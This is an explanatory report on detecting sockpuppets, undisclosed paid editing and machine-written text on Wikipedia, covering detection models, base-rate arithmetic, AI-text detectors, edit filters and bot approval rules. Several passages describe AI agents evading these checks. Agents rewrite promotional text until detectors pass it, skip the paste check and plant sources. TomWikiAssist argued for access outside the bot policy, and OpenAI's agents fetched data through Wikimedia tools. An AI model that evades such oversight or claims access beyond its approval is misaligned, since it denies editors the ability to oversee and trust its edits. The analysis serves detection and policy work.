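Here θ stands for the numbers that make up the general model, and θ′ for the same numbers after a copy of the model has trained briefly on one investigation. The general model then changes by a fraction ε of the difference θ′ − θ. Raszewski and De Kock set ε at 0.2. If a number is 1.0 in the general model and 2.0 in the trained copy, the general model's number moves a fifth of the way, to 1.2. If training on the next investigation lowers the copy's number from 1.2 to 0.7, the general model's number falls to 1.1.

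After thousands of these small steps, the general model can adapt well to a new controller with a little training, although it has not learned any one controller's style.

The researchers tested the method on the 1,355 investigations they had set aside. Its AUROC was 79.0, meaning that the model had a 79% chance of scoring a randomly chosen sockpuppet edit higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would give 50. Precision was 69.4% and recall 70.8%. Without the Reptile preparation, the same network had an AUROC of 68.3, a precision of 59.7% and a recall of 69.9%. The preparation therefore reduced false accusations but did little to help the model find more sockpuppet edits. The benefit was just as large in investigations with fewer than 20 sockpuppet edits.

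The model did badly when the edit summaries contained little information. In one investigation, the sockpuppets usually left the summary blank, and the AUROC was 54, hardly better than guessing. In another, they mostly gave the name of the section they had edited, as many innocent editors do, and the AUROC was 61. The model detected the habit in both cases but could not distinguish the sockpuppets from other editors who shared it. Nearly a quarter of all edits in the data had no summary, but the researchers calculated that a classifier that guessed on those edits and classified all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of 96.7, so blank summaries explain only a small part of the model's errors.

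These figures do not show whether the model is better or worse than its predecessors, because each study set a different task.

| Study | What the model judges | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solorio and colleagues | Whether two editors are the same person | 623 cases, with about 83 comments per editor | 73% |
| Sakib and Spezzano | Whether an account is a sockpuppet | A dataset with 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets | 82% |
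| Mielinytė and Ross | Whether an account is a sockpuppet | 4,966 accounts that used talk pages | 87% |
| Raszewski and De Kock | Whether one edit comes from a particular group | 1,355 investigations | 67% |

Raszewski and De Kock's study is the most recent and has the lowest score, but its task was the hardest. Their program had to classify a single edit from a title and a few words, while Solorio's could compare dozens of comments averaging 529 characters.

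Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their model cannot replace investigations led by people. They suggest using it as additional evidence in an open case, or to flag accounts for an investigator to look at. The next calculation is a good reason to be careful with the second use.

### Why a model cannot scan every account

In Raszewski and De Kock's tests, 34.4% of the edits came from sockpuppets, so 1,000 edits would include 344 by sockpuppets and 656 by innocent editors. With a recall of 70.8%, the model would flag about 244 of the 344. Sockpuppet edits make up 69.4% of everything it flags, so it would flag about 351 edits in total, of which about 107 would be innocent. The false-positive rate, or the share of innocent edits flagged, is therefore 107 out of 656, or about 16%.

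On a real wiki, far fewer edits come from sockpuppets. Suppose the figure is 1% and the model scans 10,000 edits. It flags 71 of the 100 sockpuppet edits and about 1,620 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about 4% of the flagged edits come from sockpuppets. This share is low because there are now 99 innocent edits for each sockpuppet edit, even though the model is as good as before at telling the two apart.

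In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

The table applies this formula to the two most recent models.

| Base rate | Precision, Raszewski and De Kock (edits) | Precision, Mielinytė and Ross (accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 90% |
| 34.4% | 69% | 82% |
| 10% | 32% | 49% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

These numbers are approximate because Raszewski and De Kock averaged their results over investigations of very different sizes, so the published figures are not exactly consistent with each other. Calculating from the model's accuracy of 77.5% instead of its precision gives a false-positive rate of about 19%, and the precision at a 1% base rate is still about 4%.

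For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, less than a twentieth of its current rate. Wikimedia's researchers warned about this problem in 2020. Most studies test on samples that are half sockpuppets, and a model that does well on them can produce far more false alarms than correct flags in real use. Mielinytė and Ross also thought that a false-positive rate of 9.8% was too high for automatic blocking.

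Judging many edits by the same account would help, because an innocent editor is less likely to look guilty in all 20 edits than in one. The benefit would be limited, though, because the errors aren't independent. An innocent editor who always leaves the edit summary blank resembles a sockpuppet with the same habit every time, so 20 blank summaries provide little more evidence than one.

Comparing accounts in pairs lowers the base rate further. A wiki with 100,000 active accounts has about five billion possible pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A program that wrongly matched only one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links.

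Such a model is much better suited to open investigations, because an editor has already found a reason for suspicion. Wikipedia had confirmed the suspicion in 74% of the 410 real investigations in Solorio's collection. At that base rate, the formula gives Raszewski and De Kock's model a precision of about 93%.

That figure is probably too high. The innocent editors in the tests only happened to edit the same articles, but a falsely accused person usually resembles the sockpuppets in some way, or nobody would have accused them. That resemblance is likely to mislead the model too, so an administrator who treats its output as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice. Testing the model on people whom investigators had cleared would have been useful, but Wikipedia does not archive those cases together, so the researchers had no practical way to collect them.

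### When AI agents do the editing

Suppose an agency runs 50 agents on one language model to promote 50 clients, while thousands of unrelated people use the same model for their own edits. Investigators could once usually infer that two accounts had the same person behind them if the same author had written their text. Now that unrelated people can share a model, investigators have to determine separately whether the same model wrote the text and whether the same person is behind it.

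Writing style may not distinguish accounts that share a controller from accounts that only share a model. Raszewski and De Kock trained their encoder on innocent edits by many people, assuming that each person wrote differently. If innocent editors use the same model as an agency, their writing may resemble the agency's as closely as the writing from the agency's own accounts resembles each other.

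A match in style is weaker evidence of a common controller when unrelated accounts match more often. In an invented example, two accounts with the same controller have matching styles 80% of the time. If unrelated human editors match 1% of the time, a match multiplies the odds of a common controller by 80. If unrelated agents that use the same model match 40% of the time, a match only doubles the odds. From a starting probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99), a match raises the probability to about 45% for the human editors and about 2% for the agents.

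Instructions and source material also affect how a model writes, so an agency's accounts may still share some phrases that other users' accounts lack. Raszewski and De Kock did not test their method on model-written edits, but recommended doing so. The method may do poorly on agents that write neat, conventional summaries, because these would resemble the sockpuppets it handled worst in their tests.

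Timing is also somewhat less useful for linking agent accounts. People edit around work and sleep, so two accounts that are always active during the same odd hours may belong to one person, but agents have no such routine. Fifty agents that start at the same minute may well share an operator, or they may use a popular program that starts every task on the hour.

CheckUser data have a similar weakness. Agents usually run on rented servers, and large cloud companies have many unrelated customers, so a shared provider is weak evidence that two accounts have the same controller. On DseWiki, a shared cloud provider was not enough to connect the edits with OpenAI. A less common address or an unusual combination of technical details would be stronger evidence.

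Shared targets can be evidence that accounts have one controller, whether people or agents write the text. If five accounts add the same little-known warehouse software company to five unrelated articles, the coincidence needs an explanation. Changing the model or the wording does not remove this evidence, because the edits must still favour the client. The evidence is strongest for obscure subjects, such as one supplier of barcode scanners, because very few unrelated people take an interest in them. It is weaker for the article on a sitting president, which thousands of unrelated people edit.

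Independent researchers followed OpenAI's agents from site to site in much this way. Fortune reports that they traced the agents to simple text-sharing sites, where more than 100 messages concerned the same task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The Wikimedia Foundation found that agents on its own sites had tried to fetch data from elsewhere through a citation tool and the note-taking tool Etherpad. In each case, investigators could look for a common task instead of a common style. However, the researchers worked from one discovery to the next, so their success is weak evidence of how often the same approach would link unrelated agents.

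| Signal | One operator runs many agents | Unrelated operators run the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | The accounts may match | Strangers' accounts may match as well |
| Timing | The accounts may share a schedule | Popular software may produce the same schedule |
| Network address | The accounts may share a provider | Many strangers share it too |
| Shared articles | Match if the accounts work for one client | Seldom match, except on popular subjects |
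| Beneficiary | The same company gains in several places | Usually different companies gain |

The fact that several accounts' edits benefit the same company does not prove that one person or group controls them. The accounts may belong to separate people who admire the company, or a rival may have made some of the edits to get it into trouble. Agents given loose goals may also choose the same subjects because they run on the same model. If several people told such agents to fill gaps in Wikipedia, and all the agents wrote about the company that made the model, an investigator could easily mistake their edits for a coordinated campaign.

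By contrast, if the agency with 50 clients uses each account for only one client, a search for shared targets will find 50 apparently separate interests. Investigators would need evidence from outside Wikipedia, such as a leaked client list, to connect the accounts.

Once investigators have a client list, Wikipedia's public edit histories become much more useful. Claire Wilmot, who reported the Portland Communications story, told Mantzarlis that the histories held plenty of material to back up what insiders had said. A client list also raises the base rate. Across a whole wiki, perhaps 1% of edits come from sockpuppets, and a test with the error rates that Raszewski and De Kock measured would be right one time in 24 when it flagged an edit. With a list, investigators can check only recent favourable edits to 50 articles about clients. If a third of those edits came from the agency, the same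 test would be right about two times in three.

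## Detecting promotional and machine-written text

Investigators who link accounts need a suspicious account to start from, whereas software that analyzes text could start from any edit. It might help editors judge whether a model wrote the text and whether the text serves somebody's interest. The answers can differ, though editors often treat the two questions as one. TomWikiAssist's articles were machine-written, but nobody has found a client behind them. Wiki-PR's writers worked for paying clients about a decade before chatbots could have helped them, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text would have missed their work.

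### Signs of AI writing

Lebleu, who blocked TomWikiAssist, co-founded a volunteer group called WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. Its members look for machine-written text that breaks the site's rules, and they maintain Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, an advice page with examples from real articles.

Many of the signs concern content. Language models tend to replace specific facts with general praise, so the inventor of a train-coupling device may be described as "a revolutionary titan of industry". A paragraph on the origin of a place name may end with a remark about its enduring legacy, and an article about a person may list the newspapers that covered them without summarising the coverage.

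Other signs are technical. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, which Wikipedia's software does not use, so pasted text may contain stray asterisks. ChatGPT sometimes leaves placeholder code where a link should be, or a link whose address ends with a tag naming ChatGPT. A reference may give an ISBN that fails its built-in arithmetic check, or the identifier of an unrelated scholarly article.

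Leftover code is strong evidence because hardly anyone would type it by hand. Style is weaker evidence because models learned to write from people, partly from Wikipedia itself, and because the signs soon go out of date. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with Lebleu, stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" were signs of chatbot writing in 2023. By 2025, volunteers had to rely more on habits of sentence structure, which mean little unless several appear together. Volunteers also look at speed. An account that produces five articles of several thousand words in five minutes is suspicious however well it writes, though an agent's operator could hide this by delaying its edits.

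In research cited in the guide, heavy users of language models correctly judged whether articles were machine-written about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as machine-written has probably made one mistake, but this holds only if about half of the pages the expert checks are machine-written. If 5% are, and the expert misjudges 10% of both human and machine-written pages, about two-thirds of the tags will be on pages written by people.

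### Statistical detectors

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a program can go through an existing text and record the probability p of each word that actually comes next. Over n words, the average surprise is

surprise = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p.

The surprise is 2 if the model gave every word a one-in-four chance, and 5 if it gave every word a one-in-32 chance. Machine-written text usually scores low because models mostly generate words to which they assign a high probability.

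The subject also affects the score, since an article on an obscure beetle contains rare words whoever writes it. To account for this, Binoculars, an open-source detector, uses two related models. It divides the text's score by a second score, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at the same points in the text. Rare subjects tend to raise both scores, and a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

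Pangram, a commercial detector, instead learns from examples. It divides a document into segments and scores each one. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) used it on 300-word passages in *How do we know if writing is AI?*. The company advises against using it on single sentences, short lists and very formulaic text, so a promoter's two-sentence addition to an old article is close to the worst case for the detector.

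Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a good test for false positives because almost none of it can be machine-written. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that Pangram flagged almost no economics papers from 2022, and Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. However, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged up to 2.2% of the articles published in a single month before generative AI was common.

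The share of machine-written text that a detector misses is harder to measure, because nobody knows which recent texts people wrote unaided. In the medical study, the detector flagged only 40% of papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. Some of those authors may have used a model only to polish a few sentences, so the detector could catch a much higher share of fully machine-written papers.

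A promoter can also run text through the detector before Wikipedia does. Pangram lets people check their own text, so an agent could rewrite a paragraph until it passes. If, hypothetically, one draft in five passed, the agent would need five drafts on average. Writing them would take a human paid editor a tedious afternoon but would add only a few cents to the cost of an agent's attempt.

### Edit filters and the paste check

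English Wikipedia has had an edit filter for possible AI-generated text since 5 December 2025 and another for possible AI-sourced citations since 16 September 2026. Filters work well on leftover chatbot output that hardly varies, such as placeholder code or the ChatGPT tag in a link, but badly on style, because a rule against the word "vibrant" would also stop many human editors.

A suspicious citation also does not show who wrote the sentence it follows. The tag in a link suggests that ChatGPT found the source, but the editor may then have read it and written the sentence unaided. The March 2026 rule against model-written content does not forbid this.

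The paste check works earlier, while somebody is still writing. Text copied from a chatbot's web page often carries hidden formatting data, or metadata. If someone pastes that text into Wikipedia's visual editor, the software detects the metadata and warns that the text may be AI-generated. The person can remove the text or keep it. English Wikipedia switched the check on by default on 24 September 2026, and the other language editions followed on 8 October.

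In 2024, Wikimedia's developers found distinctive code in text copied from Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT but thought it was too likely to change to be a reliable signal. They later decided to use it anyway, accepting that the check would miss some pasted text, as they explain in *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*. They thought a warning would still teach newcomers the rules and help experienced editors decide which edits to read closely.

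Volunteers who tried an early version found several gaps. On a phone, pasting from the clipboard did not trigger the check. With the phone's paste button, the check recognised text from Claude and ChatGPT if the tester had selected it by hand, but not if they had used the chatbot's copy button. Pasting an answer into a plain-text program first would presumably remove the metadata too.

An AI agent that writes and saves its own edits never copies anything from a chatbot's web page, so it does not encounter the paste check.

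| Check | What it inspects | When it acts | Would an agent that saves its own edits meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' list of signs | Wording, formatting and references | When a person reads the text | Only if somebody reads the edit |
| Statistical detector | Predictability or learned patterns in longer prose | When somebody runs it | Yes, but a short edit gives it little to judge |
| Edit filters | Set patterns in the edit | On saving | Yes, but text without leftovers may pass |
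| Paste check | Metadata from a chatbot's web page | On pasting into the visual editor | No |

### Estimates of how much is machine-written

The best-known estimate for Wikipedia, now more than two years old, comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff at Princeton University. They examined about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024, using Binoculars and GPTZero, a commercial detector, each set to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged about 5% of the new articles. Some of these were on innocuous subjects, and their creators had probably used AI only as a writing aid. Others promoted businesses or political interests.

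The share of flagged articles differs from the share that is machine-written. Let F be the share that a detector flags and p the true share, with r and f again the recall and the false-positive rate. Then F = p·r + (1 − p)·f, and so

p = (F − f) / (r − f).

With 5% of articles flagged (F) and a false positive rate of 1% (f), the true share of machine-written articles would be about 4% if the detector caught all of them, 5% if it caught 80%, and 10% if it caught 40%. Brooks and colleagues therefore presented their results as lower bounds. The same figures imply that people wrote about 30 of the roughly 150 flagged articles.

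In a single day, according to The Signpost, one user in the study created three articles that the detectors flagged. That day the user also changed the outcome of a war in Dibra, a region in the Balkans, from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and removed important text. A detector of machine-written prose cannot catch a one-word change or a deletion, because there is too little text to analyze. But the flagged articles drew attention to the account, and an editor who then read its history could find the other edits.

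Newer studies measure other things. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models have had an impact of about 1% in certain categories of Wikipedia articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages across the web contained AI-generated text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. That share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, up from 4.6 in the two years before. If AI-generated text in new Wikipedia articles has followed this trend even partly, the 2024 estimate is well out of date.

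### Whether the citations support the text

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors and tracks their work. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes how staff used the AI-text detector Pangram to check 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%, and none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

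They had expected invented sources, but only 7% of the articles had any. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, a fault that was harder to see because plausible sentences cited real and apparently relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

AI Cleanup's volunteers have found the same problem. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes a beetle article whose German and French references existed but had nothing to do with the text. The French one was about a different creature. A patroller who only checked that the links worked would have accepted both.

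Wiki Education did not report a comparable check of the articles Pangram had not flagged, so its figures do not show how much worse the flagged articles were. Students also misread sources when they write without a chatbot. Still, a failure rate above two-thirds is far too high for an encyclopedia, and it gave the staff a good reason to check flagged text first.

In autumn 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits almost as they made them and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged. From the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to live articles, but Pangram flagged live edits by only 5%. Staff credit the training and emails for the difference, and some participants did remove their text after a warning. But others may have learned to disguise machine-written text. Wiki Education acknowledges in its mid-2026 update, *Generative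 AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses, and mentions tools that rewrite machine text to sound human.

The verification failures came from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading the sources. An agent can avoid most of these failures by checking each sentence against its cited source. Promoters have a strong incentive to add this step, because editors can easily justify reverting text when its citation fails verification. The correlation between machine-written text and bad citations is therefore likely to be weakest among agents whose operators care most about keeping the text online.

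### Promotional wording and paid articles

Promotional tone is a poor clue to a hidden interest, partly because language models write that way without being asked. Wikipedia's volunteer-written guide "Signs of AI writing" reports that models often drift towards advertising language even when told to write like an encyclopedia, and that newer models do it more subtly. A student who uses a chatbot to write about a shopping centre may therefore produce promotional text even though nobody paid for it.

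Human newcomers also write promotional text. An October 2024 analysis reported on Wikipedia's Tone Check page found "peacock words", which praise a subject without informing the reader, in 56% of newer editors' edits that added new content to English Wikipedia. Even if every paid edit contained such words, finding them would less than double the odds that an edit was paid for, because more than half of ordinary newcomers' content additions contain them too.

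In the same analysis, other editors reverted 22% of the edits with peacock words, and these edits were 46.7% more likely to be reverted than the rest. The 78% that were not reverted were probably mostly harmless. But a promoter would need a far lower survival rate than 78%, since the agent in the break-even example made a profit at about 1%.

Wikimedia's Tone Check tries to catch such wording before publication. A small language model reads new text in the visual editor and estimates the probability that it is promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective. The default threshold for prompting the writer to reconsider the tone is 0.8, according to the program's source code, *ToneCheck.js*. Writers can dismiss the prompt and publish anyway. The software tags published edits in which it detected a problem.

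Wikimedia tested Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias by showing it to one group of newer editors and withholding it from another. Wikimedia's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks of the test, in September 2025. The tool's prompt appeared in 125 of the test group's 1,377 published edits with new content, or 9%. Writers dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of the edits where it appeared. Few writers abandoned their edits because of the prompt. Those who saw it completed 66.7% of their edits, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group.

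Edits where the prompt appeared were reverted 5.3% less often on computers and 19% less often on phones than similar edits in the control group. These early results are based on few edits, so the differences could be due to chance. When writers changed their text after seeing the prompt, the revert rate was about half that of the control group. That comparison overstates the tool's effect, since people who accept advice were probably more careful to begin with.

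The early results were good enough for Wikimedia to run a longer trial, after which it made Tone Check a default feature on the three Wikipedias. A related feature, which asks newcomers to repair the tone of existing articles, ran for four months on four Wikipedias in 2026. Wikimedia found that newcomers completed 38.7% more of these tasks than of the usual copyediting tasks, with no drop in quality.

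Tone Check was designed for people who want to write neutrally but do not know how. It can also help promoters make their text less conspicuous. Once "the region's leading provider of innovative storage solutions" becomes "a storage company", readers have less reason to wonder who wrote the sentence, and the company is still mentioned. AI Cleanup's volunteers similarly warn other editors that removing the surface signs of machine writing can leave factual errors in place and make them harder to find.

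Another approach is to look for paid articles directly. In 2020, Nikesh Joshi, Francesca Spezzano, Mayson Green and Elijah Hill published a program that combined features of an article's content with its creator's editing history. They tested it on English Wikipedia articles that included known undisclosed paid ones. Its AUROC was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and its average precision was 0.91. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an average precision of 0.92 when it used editing history alone to identify paid editors.

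Editing history is useful here because it contains evidence that remains even after the prose is polished. The Orangemoody accounts, for example, made trivial edits to gain autoconfirmed status and then published articles about businesses. But the known paid articles used to train a detection program come from editors who got caught, so the program learns the habits those editors shared. An agent can avoid those habits by making useful edits for months before it publishes anything for a client. The low base rate of paid articles on a live wiki would also reduce precision, as it did for the sockpuppet models.

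### A neutral sentence that favours one vendor

An agent might add this sentence to the article on inventory management: "Warehouse systems such as Palletra update stock counts when a worker scans a barcode." Palletra is a company invented for this example. The sentence cites a trade magazine that describes exactly this feature.

None of the checks so far would give an editor much reason to object. The sentence contains no praise or leftover code, and the source supports it. At 14 words, it is too short for a statistical detector. Its only fault is that it mentions Palletra, a minor vendor, but none of Palletra's larger rivals. Software that examines the sentence alone cannot detect that omission.

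An editor could find the fault by comparing the article with the literature. If 40 independent books and articles on warehouse software mention vendors 200 times in all, and four of those mentions are of Palletra, someone who chose an example in proportion to coverage would pick Palletra 2% of the time. One unusual choice is weak evidence, because people often write about the product they use at work. But if Palletra were the only example in five articles, the chance of five independent choices producing that result would be about three in a billion.

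The choices may not have been independent. A warehouse manager who uses Palletra every day might add it to all five articles without being paid. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence against coincidence than against unpaid enthusiasm. An editor can repair the article without knowing why the example was added, either by naming the vendors that the literature mentions most or by removing the example.

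The main obstacle is the work required to check the sentence. The agent produced it in seconds, but a volunteer would need hours to read 40 sources, and few would do that for a sentence that sounds normal.

### When the promotion is in the source

The comparison also assumes that the literature is independent, but a promoter can add to it. Agents can do what Wiki-PR's staff did by hand. One agent plants a "guide to choosing warehouse software" that ranks Palletra first, and another cites it on Wikipedia, summarising the guide's praise in neutral words.

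Machine-written websites have made such sources much more plentiful. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites, or about 14 per site. Many of the editors who added the references probably acted in good faith and took the first source that fitted. The count is evidence that such sites get into an encyclopedia easily, but it doesn't measure how many of them exist to promote a client.

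According to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, are working on a moderation tool for this problem. A list of known sites should help with existing references, but it will do less against a promoter who can set up a new site for little more than the price of a web address.

Requiring better sources is more promising because it raises costs for promoters but not for volunteers, who cite articles that already exist. If the agent in the break-even example first had to get an article into a respectable trade magazine, at a hypothetical cost of 300, its break-even survival rate would rise from about 1% to about 31%. But a promoter can cite the same planted article in several edits. If it is used in five, it adds only 60 to the cost of each, and the break-even rate falls to about 7%.

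Editors can reduce that advantage by asking where a source got its information. Ten websites that reprint a company's press release amount to one source, written by the company. An editor who counts them as ten will conclude that Palletra is well known, and the comparison with the literature will reinforce the bias instead of revealing it.

### When a person is accused

People wrongly flagged for using AI have little means of clearing themselves. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on an online forum, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article that was mostly their own work. The editor says their complaints to the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation's trust and safety team were unsuccessful. This is the editor's side of a dispute that was still going on.

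The same editor points to an exchange about Fern Cave, a site in California that is important to the Modoc people. The writer of the text had to deny four times that they had used AI. As a trap, an editor had also hidden zero-size text in the discussion, which a person would not see but a chatbot given the whole page might respond to. No one responded to the hidden text. This fits the writer's denial but doesn't prove it, since the writer could have used a chatbot for the article and answered the questions unaided.

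Writers working in a second language may be at particular risk. The medical study notes that writing in a second language may affect a detector's performance, and suggests that such writers are likely to turn to language models for help. A flag on their work is therefore hard to interpret. Volunteers testing the paste check similarly said that a good deal of AI use on English Wikipedia comes from people who are not confident enough to write in English without it.

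The usual view is that a detector's flag should start a review and a person should make the decision. English Wikipedia's editors follow this rule when deleting pages. 林 reports that even a very high detector score is not enough to justify speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. AI Cleanup's guide advises volunteers to check the sources, look at the editor's other recent work and ask before accusing anyone.

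Wiki Education has put a version of this into practice. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and then ask the writer to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the writer can, the text may go back. A writer who did not use a chatbot still has to do this work, but can succeed because they only have to show that the sources support the text, not prove that they wrote it without one.

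A promoter can pass the same test. Palletra's marketing department could quote the trade magazine's sentence about barcodes within a minute, and the reviewer would have to restore the text. To catch the bias, the reviewer would also have to check which vendors other sources name and whether anyone at Palletra was involved in the magazine's article.

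## Approval and bans for automated editors

The sentence about Palletra would pass any reasonable check of its wording and source, but it could still be excluded by a rule that forbids edits based on who or what made them, regardless of quality. English Wikipedia has two such rules. It requires bots to get approval, and in March 2026 it banned model-written article text.

### How a bot gets approval

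A volunteer who has written a program to replace dead links with archived copies, for example, files a public request that names the operator, the bot's account and the task, and explains how the program works. Anyone may comment, even without an account. According to Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms, the discussion has to establish both that editors want the task done and that the program is technically sound.

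A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of editors experienced with bots, then authorises a trial, often of about 50 edits. Editors review the results and may ask for changes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and the account gets a bot flag. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Patrollers no longer have to scroll past thousands of repaired links, but they also see less of what the bot does, so an agent used for promotion would be harder to catch if it had a flag.

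The policy also limits non-urgent tasks to roughly one edit every ten seconds. That still allows 8,640 edits a day, more than 20 times the combined daily average of the agents on DseWiki. The limit protects the servers and gives people time to stop a malfunction, but it wouldn't constrain a covert promoter, who would edit more slowly than that.

The group can withdraw its approval if a task causes trouble. Approval also lapses when neither the bot nor its operator has done anything on the site for two years. Editors give a week's notice first, and an operator who returns later has to apply again.

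### Narrow tasks and open-ended agents

Bots have written many articles under rules like these. In 2002, a program called rambot created articles on tens of thousands of American towns from census data. By 2013, Lsjbot had written a million short articles across several language editions, many of them on plant and animal species. Both filled in templates from a database, so if a template put the population figure in the wrong place, the mistake would appear in every article, and anyone who looked at the first few would find it.

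A trial works well for such programs. If each edit goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n trial edits contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 edits and an error rate of 5.8%, that chance is only 5%, so a clean trial makes a true rate much above 6% unlikely. This assumes that later edits are of the same kind as the trial edits.

Anti-vandalism bots such as ClueBot NG are less mechanical, because a neural network judges each edit separately. But these bots change articles only by undoing edits, and any editor can restore the text.

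The trial assumes that an agent's later edits will resemble its trial edits, which doesn't hold for an agent that chooses its own articles. Editors learn very little from fifty sound edits about beetles about how the agent will treat its operator's competitors. The operator can also change the model or the instructions after the trial. TomWikiAssist's operator appears to have changed its code within days, between the two uses of the stop string.

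An approval request for an agent told to "improve coverage of our field" would be hard to write, because that instruction covers thousands of possible edits, some welcome and some not. Editors can discuss whether they want dead links repaired, so the same agent could probably win approval for a smaller job, such as repairing links in articles about warehouse software. The approval process can therefore work for agents if their operators give up most of the freedom that makes an agent different from a bot.

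If a program that can only repair links needs approval, a program that can write anything needs it more. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, report that TomWikiAssist instead argued for access outside the bot policy because an AI agent is more than a bot and different from one.

### Whether bot-like editing covers an agent

English Wikipedia's bot policy also has a rule on bot-like editing. Editors who make fast or large-scale edits that are careless or unwanted have to stop, whether they make them by hand or with a program. In early 2026, volunteers disagreed about whether this rule already covered AI agents, since an agent can work as slowly as a person.

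The policy gap is older than AI agents. In *Bot policy/Archive 29* (2020), from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor discussing a new editing tool wrote that the policy covered all bot-like editing, but that no policy then forbade using a tool for edits that weren't bot-like.

An agent known to save its own edits needs bot approval at any speed, so the dispute matters less for such an agent than it seems to. Editors need the rule on bot-like editing when they cannot tell whether an account is automated, but that rule does not cover an agent that edits at a human pace. Extending it to slow edits would not help much, because it would then apply to every editor.

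An operator who approves each change before saving it is in a different position from one whose program edits by itself. But an operator could click "save" on 200 drafts without reading them, and the edit history would look the same as if they had read them all.

### From a failed draft to the March 2026 ban

Bot approval does not apply to people who paste in a chatbot's answer by hand, so editors needed a separate rule for AI-generated text, which took them three years to agree on. Volunteers drafted a broad policy on language models in 2023, but it never won enough support. Many editors were reluctant to adopt blanket rules because Wikipedia already relied on some automation and because AI tools might prove useful later, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

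Wikipedia editors found it easier to agree on deletion, and in August 2025 they adopted a speedy deletion criterion for AI-generated pages whose text nobody has reviewed. A volunteer quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem unless others can delete it just as quickly. To delete a page under this criterion, an administrator needs solid evidence, such as references to works that do not exist or text addressed to the chatbot's user.

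The criterion suits pages whose creators did not read them. An agent that checks its references and removes stray remarks leaves no evidence that its page went unread. The criterion also applies only to whole pages, so editors cannot use it to remove a sentence from an old article. Administrators still have to delete the pages. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that 411 administrators were active in April 2026, a record low and about half of all those with administrator rights.

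On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline on writing with language models. Willison (2025) quotes its central rule, that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch." The rule covered TomWikiAssist's new articles but not its edits to existing ones. A more detailed version later did not pass, although the editor who summed up the discussion found support for better guidelines in the same spirit.

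Lebleu put forward another version, based on a proposal by the editor Kowal2701, and did not expect it to last because the community had been so divided. But administrators were receiving more and more complaints about language models, and opinion had shifted. Editors accepted the new guideline on 20 March 2026. 404 Media gives the vote as 40 to 2 and other reports give 44 to 2, so about 95% of participants were in favour on either count. Bluerasberry and colleagues describe the result as a "SNOW-like consensus", Wikipedia's shorthand for an outcome so lopsided that more discussion would be pointless.

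Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. In the days after the vote, the guideline allowed "refinements" to an editor's own text. By late April, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits", which gives editors less scope to have a model rephrase a whole paragraph.

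The guideline also allows translation from other language editions under separate rules. The translator must know the other language well enough to confirm the result and must check the original article's sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A promoter could try to exploit the translation rules by publishing a promotional article in a small edition with few patrollers and then translating it. The English version would still have to meet English Wikipedia's standards, but the promoter could truthfully say that the text was a permitted translation.

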